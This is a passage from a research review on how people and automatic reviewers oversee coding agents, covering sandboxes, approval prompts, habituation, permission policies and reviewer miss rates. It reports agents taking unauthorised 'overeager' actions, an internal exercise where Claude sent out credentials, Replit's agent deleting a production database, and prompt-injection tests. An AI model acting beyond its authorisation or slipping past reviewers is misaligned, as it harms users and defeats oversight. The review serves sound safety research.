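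A second experiment, with 15 experienced vi users, explained why the held pedal worked by adding a latching pedal, which the user pressed once to start inserting and again to stop. On the stricter count of errors, the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard, and the held pedal was much better than both. Having to hold the pedal down to stay in the mode therefore helped more than using a foot did.

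People who deliberately pressed a key or a latching pedal to change modes still lost track of the mode soon afterwards. This weakens the argument, drawn from Norman's work, that people know a control's state better if they changed it themselves. Typing `/sandbox` is like pressing the latching pedal, because the user acts once and the software then maintains the state.

Nobody can hold down a pedal for an agent that runs for hours, and people often use agents so they can leave them alone. The held pedal might still suggest a way to handle exceptions. If a developer needs to lift a limit, the harness could require them to renew the exception regularly and restore the limit when the renewals stop. Sellen and colleagues didn't test that, but releasing the pedal in their editor also always returned the user to the same mode.

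Experienced users pressed Escape an extra time to make sure they were in the cursor-moving mode. This was safe because pressing Escape again didn't change the mode, whereas an extra press of the latching pedal would have switched it. A command that turns on a safety control should likewise be safe to repeat, so that a developer who isn't sure it's on can run it again.

Ambient controls depend more on the display than invoked ones do, since the user may not remember any action that turned them on. The pink screen result is encouraging, but the screen was a far stronger signal than the label in a coding agent's status bar. Sellen and colleagues distinguish feedback that lasts throughout a mode from brief feedback, and feedback that demands attention from feedback that people can avoid. A status-bar label lasts but is easy to avoid, while a warning printed only at startup is also easy to avoid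 and soon scrolls away.

The experiment differs from using an agent in how often the mode changes and how quickly an error appears. The subjects switched modes about 150 times in each text, and a mistake usually showed on the screen at once. A developer may set an agent's sandbox once and, if it is off, see nothing unusual all day. The developer has fewer chances to confuse the modes, but a single error can last the whole session.

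### Knowing that a mode is on without knowing what it covers

Private browsing is a familiar explicitly invoked control. It mainly stops a browser from keeping history and cookies on the user's device, but it doesn't hide the user from websites, employers or internet providers. In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested whether people know this after reading the explanation a browser displays when private mode opens.

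The researchers recruited 460 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of 13 explanations, presented as coming from an invented browser called Onyx. Twelve came from real browsers and one was a deliberately vague control message. Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations. Most questions asked about normal and private browsing separately, so the answers for the two modes can be compared.

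| What is still possible in both modes | Wrong about normal mode | Wrong about private mode |
|---|---|---|
| Google can link searches to a user who is logged in | 1.5% | 56.3% |
| A website can estimate the user's location | 5.2% | 40.2% |
| An employer can track browsing on its network | 1.1% | 37.0% |
| A website can see the user's IP address | 0.7% | 25.2% |
| The government can track browsing | 4.1% | 22.6% |
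| The internet provider can track browsing | 3.0% | 22.0% |

Almost everyone answered correctly about normal browsing, so they knew that employers and providers can watch it. Their mistakes were about what private mode adds. Only 5.2% thought private browsing would appear in the browser's history menu, so most understood its central function, but many reasoned that if the browser saves no history, nobody else has it either.

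Better wording helped only slightly. On the 14 situations whose correct answer didn't depend on the browser or the circumstances, people who read the vague message got 10.4 right on average. Those who read Chrome's desktop explanation got 11.1, and those who read the earlier version of it got 11.3. Both state that employers, internet providers and websites may still see the user's activity. No other explanation did significantly better than the vague message, although those from Firefox and Brave included similar cautions.

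Participants who spent more of their own browsing time in private mode didn't do better either. A plausible reason is that private mode gives no sign when an employer records a visit, so using it does little to correct people's misunderstandings.

*Away From Prying Eyes* found a similar problem among people whose browsing researchers had observed. Private browsing addressed participants' concerns about other users of the same computer, but they overestimated how well it protected them from tracking and targeted advertising. Private mode appeared in only 4% of 167,128 observed browsing sessions. An explicitly invoked control can therefore be well known and still be off nearly all the time, though the 4% figure doesn't show how often people forgot to use it, since many sessions don't call for private mode.

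A developer who turns on a coding agent's sandbox may expect it to cover everything the agent does. The name doesn't tell them that Claude Code's sandbox leaves out the file tools and hooks. An ambient control may create fewer false expectations if the user doesn't know about it, but a visible label could lead to the same mistake. Wu and colleagues tested only a mode that someone had turned on, so their results can't show which kind of control misleads users more.

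Participants in the private browsing study were also members of the public answering questions about an imaginary user, and only 11.5% had a technical background. Developers might know more about what their tools cover, but participants with technical backgrounds didn't score significantly higher, and a sandbox with exclusions and retries is harder to predict than private browsing.

### Do people attend to prompts?

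An approval prompt appears without the user doing anything, but it protects users only if they read it and make a decision. Android phones once had a similar control. Before installing an app, users saw a list of the permissions it wanted, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and could accept them all or cancel.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online in 2011 and interviewed 25 others, who installed apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. The permissions screen appeared at every installation, as intended, but it failed as a control because people didn't notice it.

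Few people understood what they were approving. Three per cent of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly, and 24% of the laboratory participants showed competent but imperfect understanding. The paper uses a model in which a person must notice a warning, understand it, believe it and care about it before acting on it. Someone who fails at one step doesn't reach the next, so better wording wouldn't have helped the people who never looked at the warnings.

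A majority of survey respondents said they had at some point cancelled an installation because of its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could give concrete details of having done so. Although the samples differed, the gap is a reason to be careful about self-reported vigilance.

Felt and colleagues saw some hope in the attentive minority of users, who could warn everyone else through app reviews. That works because thousands of people install the same app. An agent's command usually appears once, to one developer, so a colleague who reads prompts carefully can't protect a developer who doesn't.

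Attention to warnings also fades with repetition, which researchers call habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments that followed habituation over time. In the first, researchers tracked participants' eye movements and scanned their brains as the participants viewed warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined during the week and recovered only partly between days.

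The second experiment ran for three weeks and used privacy warnings that appeared when participants installed apps on their own mobile devices. Participants heeded the warnings substantially less over time. When the warnings changed their appearance, for example with a red background or a zoom effect, adherence fell more slowly and was still high at the end. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the researchers' own university, reports a 20 per cent improvement in attention and adherence.

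The explanation is that the brain stores a model of a familiar warning and responds less when a new one matches it. This is a problem for approval prompts, because prompts from one agent tend to look alike whatever the command does. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier study of browser warnings, by Sunshine and colleagues, in which people remembered their answers to previous warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk had changed. A developer who has approved thirty test runs might approve a database reset in the same way.

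Vance and colleagues criticise earlier laboratory studies for showing people unrealistically many warnings in a short session. Those sessions may be the closer comparison for a developer who approves an agent's commands by hand. They review an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw a rapid series of similar messages, and only 14% immediately noticed when the content changed. In another experiment, the share who noticed a change fell to a third when a message was shown more often.

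Reducing the number of prompts is probably a better first step than changing the look of every prompt, which would treat harmless and dangerous commands alike. A sandbox can help if it leaves prompts only for the few commands that need to cross its boundary. Repetition doesn't weaken the sandbox's own limits. Users who asked for a prompt may start out more interested in it, but they habituate to it just as they would to a default one.

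Judging an agent's command differs from judging an app in other ways. A phone user who refuses permissions loses an app, while a developer who refuses a command interrupts work they requested. The developer may also be busy with something else when the prompt arrives and have to work out why the agent proposed the command. But developers probably understand commands better than most phone users understood permissions.

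## Experiments with agents: permission policies and automatic reviewers

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with AI agents. Several studies test ways to show users fewer approval prompts, either by having them write rules in advance or by having a second model judge each action for them.

### Rules that users write in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed how 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

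One group allowed or denied every action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, so eight ran automatically and ten went to the participant for a decision. The third group wrote a policy before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Under these policies, five required actions outside the four categories, such as adding the trip to a calendar, ran automatically.

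| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The written policy gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The policy group saw far fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action, but did not reliably save time. The first two groups completed 94.1% and 96.9% of the required actions, and the policy group's completion rate was also high.

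Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most rules left the decision to them. They were prompted about 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions and approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

A written policy is explicitly invoked when the user sets it up and ambient from then on, and each part failed in a different way. The 15 actions that ran under "allow" rules did so because someone wrote a rule that was too loose during setup. Some rules written at setup could also have been stricter. Every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That was a reasonable choice, since they couldn't know in advance that all of these actions would be overreach.

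The 133 approvals belong to the ambient part. The prompt appeared every time, as the rule required, and the participant said yes.

A real product could also fail by mislabelling tools, which the experiment ruled out because Yan set the labels beforehand. To enforce "never delete", software has to recognise which of the agent's tools delete things. Yan built a classifier for this and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have covered, or 11% when it referred doubtful cases to the user. This is an ambient failure, because the label is the context signal and the user gets no message when a wrong label keeps a rule from applying.

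The policy group approved two thirds of the overreach prompts it saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action, and this is harder to explain. Some of the gap could be selection, since people who had written "never" didn't get prompts for those actions. But selection can't explain all of it, because 60% of all overreach in the policy group ran, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that the important limits were already in place, though Yan's data can't show this. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so the policy group apparently didn't feel less protected.

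The day was scripted, no real money or messages were at risk, and a session took about 11 minutes. Developers who use their own rules for months might write better ones.

### Misses and false alarms

In Yan's second group, the model referred every overreach action to the participant, so the experiment can't show what happens when an automatic reviewer gets one wrong. A reviewer can make two kinds of error. It can miss an action that the user didn't authorise and let it run, or it can raise a false alarm and block one that the user did authorise:

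miss rate = unauthorised actions approved ÷ all unauthorised actions

false-alarm rate = authorised actions blocked ÷ all authorised actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for Claude Code's reviewer. The reviewer first runs a fast filter that flags any doubtful action, then a slower stage that reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them.

| | False alarms in 10,000 real tool calls | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
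|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 20 but more than doubles the misses. Users complain about false alarms, and having fewer makes the product much more pleasant to use, but they may never see the additional misses.

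The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from 52 actions. From sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, much as Norman's collection omitted slips that nobody caught.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without meaning to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

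Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox. The two companies used different test sets, so these numbers don't show which reviewer is better.

### Why a wrong approval leaves nothing to notice

Trębacz and colleagues also give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the reviewer considered the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

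So the user had to respond three times. If one of the 713 approvals was wrong, the command ran and the session looked the same as if the approval had been right. The user would probably first notice the mistake through the damage it caused. A user who wrongly approves a prompt has at least had the command on screen and may remember it when something breaks.

False alarms leave more of a record than wrong approvals do. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex manual, describes a list of up to ten recent denials per conversation, from which the user can approve one action for a single retry. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. A wrong approval doesn't count towards either limit. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred fail-safe defaults because of the same asymmetry.

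Users may find it easier to notice a missing reviewer than a mistaken one. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), when a session should start in auto mode but can't, it starts in manual mode instead. Someone used to working without interruptions would then get approval prompts.

### When the request is ambiguous

Automatic reviewers have the most trouble when the user hasn't said exactly what the agent may touch. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on such requests using AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests vary from naming a single target to asking the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers, where not every job is the user's to cancel.

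The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. The benchmark's answer key classed 142 of them as unauthorised, and 115 of those (81%) ran. The reviewer also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (20%).

Two separate failures make up the 81%. Auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that developers can check those through version control. The agent made 93 such edits, of which 51 were unauthorised, and all 51 went through. A better reviewer wouldn't close this coverage gap. Auto mode reviewed the other 91 unauthorised actions and approved 64 of them (70%).

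The coverage gap is partly due to the test environment. The researchers represented jobs and stored files as records in the project folder, so editing a record changed the simulated system itself. On a real cluster, editing a local file would not usually cancel anyone's job. The gap is more realistic for projects that keep live configuration in the repository, an example Ji and colleagues give.

The same model completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with permission checks turned off and 32.8% with auto mode, so the reviewer made little difference overall. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets next to each other.

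*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models and three products.

| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.311 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex 0.164.0 | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code 0.26.1 | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three reviewers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of unauthorised actions and 10% of authorised ones, so users could infer almost nothing from a denial about whether the action was authorised. Readers can't use the table to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only the actions its own agent proposed, and Claude Code's agent proposed far fewer unauthorised actions than Codex's.

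Using a stronger reviewing model did not reliably improve review. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions to such a model, misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever a case reached the second stage, and Claude Code fails closed, treating a missing verdict as a denial. This also raised false alarms from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

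Across the three products, the agents proposed 143 unauthorised actions. In 132 of these cases, the rule that made the action unauthorised appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output, so the reviewer had never received it and couldn't apply it. The high miss rates therefore reflect how readily reviewers approve an action when the rules are missing, more than how well they follow rules.

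Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to each request, for example that the agent may delete only development environment files that belong to the user alex and to the "auth" component. When the reviewers judged the same actions again, their miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. False alarms fell to 2% or 3%.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In the original runs, 91 of 384 tasks ended with unauthorised changes. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) also finds that agents tend to fill in missing instructions themselves. In its tests of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

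An ambient reviewer thus works much better after the user has explicitly stated a limit, but people can forget to do this. The researchers took the wording of their limits from the answer key, so it was complete and correct, whereas a busy developer's wording might not be. Yan's participants mostly avoided committing to a firm rule, even when the interface included a prompt for one.

A stated limit is also weaker than a deny rule. In one Codex run with the limits included, the reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but still approved 16 of them. For nearly all of those approvals, it mentioned in its explanation that the effect was small or reversible.

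### People and a reviewer judging the same command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the reviewer with people. A research company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

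Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission prompts. This decline and Anthropic's report that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts both fit the research on habituation.

The comparison probably overstates the automatic reviewer's advantage over people. The testers weren't working on their own code and knew they were being evaluated, so they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a model to catch. Anthropic published the result to justify changing a default. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to explain by the set-up alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which assumes they will read more carefully than the average tester did.

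The prompt appeared in all of these sessions, so the test measured whether people notice a dangerous command in front of them, not whether they would notice that the prompt had failed to appear. Yan's participants also had working controls throughout, and AmPermBench has no human users. To measure how often people notice an absent control, researchers would have to turn it off in some sessions without telling participants, and record who noticed and when.

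### Attacks and requests that look authorised

The published results for auto mode are better against attackers than in these tests, where the ambiguity came from cooperative users. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed.

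Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. The reviewer can't have contributed much to that result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed. A reviewer may have made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, but full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer.

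A reviewer that judges intent has little evidence to work with when the harmful instruction seems to come from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which an apparently authorised request led Claude to send out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, work in that situation.

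## Usage data and surveys: what people approve and what they leave on

Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants worked in artificial settings. Data from ordinary work avoids this problem. Vendors can count how often users approve a prompt, interrupt an agent or turn prompts off, and researchers can ask developers what they were thinking.

### What an approval rate can and can't show

When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026 it reported 97%. Neither post gives the period covered or the counting method, so the rise may not mean that users became less careful.

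Anthropic says a rate this high suggests that many users click through reflexively, although it also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 prompts show a dangerous command, and compare two invented users:

| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused, out of 100 | 90 | 3 |
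| Harmless commands refused, out of 9,900 | 200 | 297 |
| Share of all prompts approved | 97.1% | 97.0% |

The second user refuses 3% of prompts at random. The two users' approval rates are almost identical, but the first catches 30 times as many dangerous commands. Telling them apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment with hired testers. The 13.6% refusal rate in that experiment is therefore much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

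Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people do push back in some dialogues. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different design, and users have little reason to reject a routine request to run the tests.

Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and the rate across all sessions is presumably far lower.

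### Fewer prompts

Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. An unofficial summary of the 2025 announcement, *Claude Code sandboxing*, attributes the figure to internal testing.

That reduction depended on automatic approval of sandboxed commands, so a developer who turns on the sandbox in a newer version but stays in manual mode may see a much smaller drop. The figure also measures interruptions rather than accidents, and turning off every permission check would eliminate prompts without making the agent safer.

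Cursor's automatic reviewer is on by default for new users, but existing users have to turn it on themselves. If Cursor published how many have done so, the figure would be useful evidence of how defaults affect use. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it considers, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. They also mention that some business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, but this can't be compared with the 7% because one counts actions and the other counts chats.

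### Permissions that people leave on

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed every command for a programming language, such as any that starts with `python`. Since a Python program can do almost anything, Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent to allowing every command. If all three percentages are of the same group of users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

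The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic collected these figures before it made auto mode the default, so current behaviour may differ.

Like Yan's written policies, a standing permission is explicitly invoked once and ambient afterwards, but unlike them it removes a check. A developer who allowed `python` commands in March to get through a tedious afternoon still has the rule in September. The rule suppresses the approval prompt, so nothing on the screen shows when it applies.

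The 97% approval rate leaves out many actions that people no longer approve or deny individually, because a user in bypass mode sees no permission prompts and a user with a broad rule sees fewer.

Auto mode ignores the broadest rules because they would let commands skip the reviewer, but those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who switches from auto to manual mode before a delicate task, intending to check each command, may therefore have less protection from Python commands than before, because they run with neither a reviewer nor a prompt.

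Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies use to build agents. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Claude could identify no safeguards for the remaining fifth, which is a rough estimate of how often they are missing. The true share could be lower, because some safeguards don't show up in the text that Claude read, or higher, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

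### What changes with experience

The same study compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have had. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the period between Claude starting work and stopping.

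Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the company also lists other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

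The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and its subheading says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still ended without one.

Experienced users' higher interruption rate is weak evidence that they would catch a harmful command, because people interrupt mostly to steer the work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the second was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is about stopping a dangerous action, though the list is not exhaustive.

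Users who supervise an agent by watching it would also have to react quickly. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes files can finish much sooner. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, and few people watch a terminal for that long. Anthropic calls this kind of supervision fallible because it relies on users being technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course.

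### A survey of 203 developers

Usage data can't show whether someone who approves commands freely is careless in general. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers about their code reviews and their approvals in the same questionnaire. They recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

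The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They removed 122 for reasons such as duplicate answers, failed attention checks and, in five cases, respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. They then dropped 251 people who had finished in under 13 minutes, and seven more after reading suspicious responses individually. All 251 came through social media, where participants could receive a $6 gift card. The strict screening was sensible, but it probably removed some honest people who answer quickly.

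The researchers asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action without close review.

| Group | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all generated code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Other developers | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Knew of none | 20 of 46 (43%) |

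The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with careful code reviewers having less than half the other group's odds of approving commands without a close look, or somewhat higher odds. The survey shows that many people who read code carefully don't read commands as carefully, but it doesn't prove that the two habits are unrelated.

"At least one of seven" is an easy threshold to meet. For single types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues note that a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk. Still, one developer in five often approves access to secrets quickly, which is probably unsafe in most projects.

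Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed, were less likely to quickly approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Unlike a diff, an approval prompt for a shell command usually doesn't show what the command will change.

The link between knowing of incidents and approving more freely is more surprising. It remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents (odds ratio 2.76, 95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78), so it probably isn't just a result of heavy users hearing about more incidents and approving more freely. People who approve freely may also be more likely to have an incident of their own, so the causation could run the other way. The survey took place at one point in time and can't establish the direction.

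None of 80 comparisons found that developers who were more worried about agents reported using more safeguards, and none of 110 found this for developers who gave their agents more autonomy. If worry and risk prompted people to turn on controls, the effect should have appeared in some of these comparisons, although a sample of 203 developers could miss weak effects.

Respondents seem to want protection that doesn't depend on their attention. When the researchers asked what would make them grant an agent more autonomy, 34% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limits on what the agent can do, and 35% mentioned being able to see what it does and why. One developer would be more comfortable if it were "difficult for the agent to create a large, silent failure".

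### How practitioners decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. They recruited participants through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. On a separate question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. People can pay attention without reading every word, but the gap between 47.7% and 70.1% suggests that the answers depend a good deal on how the question was worded.

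Most respondents said they adjust their attention to the risk, with 76.6% checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully and 63.6% looking harder at unexpected requests. If these reports are accurate, an average approval rate mixes quick approvals of harmless commands with slower decisions about a few important ones. The hired testers' poor results suggest that people may overestimate how well they adjust their attention.

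The limits people state also don't match what their tools allow. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, while 98.1% said they were more comfortable granting read-only permissions. But read access is all an agent needs to get the contents of a password file. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer by default, so a developer who is firmly against sharing credentials can have a setup that lets the agent read them without a permission request.

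One interviewee, who was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, did notice when the prompts stopped. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee concluded that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that it may have found a permitted alternative. The interviewee noticed the change because they had just been refusing prompts, but couldn't tell from it whether a control had failed.

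The study also argues against inferring what someone wants from their past approvals. Interviewees said they had approved requests because of deadlines or fatigue, so a product that learns from their clicks could turn a few hurried or tired approvals into a permanent permission. "Don't ask again" has the same weakness, though at least the user chooses it.

### Trusting the sandbox

Automatically approving commands because they run in a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is running and has the right limits. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the deletion to a sandbox configuration that allowed writes to production during development work.

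They also describe how limits that start out correct can become too loose. Each "always allow" click widens what the agent may do, and most products have no way to narrow it again. Of the 21 agent systems they examined as of April 2026, only two supported reducing permissions in any way. A developer's limits could loosen considerably over a year without the developer making any decision that seemed important.

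Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation. When the sandbox blocks a task, the easiest fix is often to allow a broader exception.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they pay less attention to requests there. That is sensible when the sandbox is working, but not when it has failed to start. The published results don't show how many participants had checked that the isolation was working.

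### Putting logs and surveys together

Usage logs and surveys show similar patterns. Attention declines with familiarity, both in what people report and in the refusal rates of Anthropic's testers. Many users also watch the agent and step in, as 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents and 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' said they did. They mostly step in to correct the work. In the survey of 203 developers, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Corrections are also the most common reason for stepping in in Anthropic's logs.

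Usage logs could show that a Claude Code session ran without a sandbox, but not whether the developer had decided against one or thought it was on. Only the second case is a silent failure. Surveys can record what people believe about their controls, but not whether they are right. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 53% said they restricted what their agents could access, but nobody inspected their machines to see whether the restrictions worked. Only 20% said they logged or audited agent actions, so most respondents might have trouble checking for themselves.

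A vendor could combine usage data and surveys by occasionally asking users during a session whether they think the sandbox is on, then comparing their answers with its actual state. The question would remind people to check, so only each user's first one or two answers would be reliable. Browser makers have used a similar method to study warnings.

### Browser warnings in the field

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million security warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share their data. People clicked through between 7% and 23% of the warnings about malware and phishing, depending on the browser and the threat. For warnings about a website's encryption certificate, the rate was 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. These rates are lower than earlier laboratory studies had led people to expect, since those studies had given the impression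 that almost everyone ignores such warnings.

The same kind of prompt can have very different results in two products, and part of the difference may come from who saw the warnings. Firefox remembered a user's exceptions by default, while Chrome asked again, so people who routinely visited a site with a faulty certificate kept adding to Chrome's count of bypassed warnings. Claude Code's allow rules distort its approval rate in the same way as Firefox's saved exceptions.

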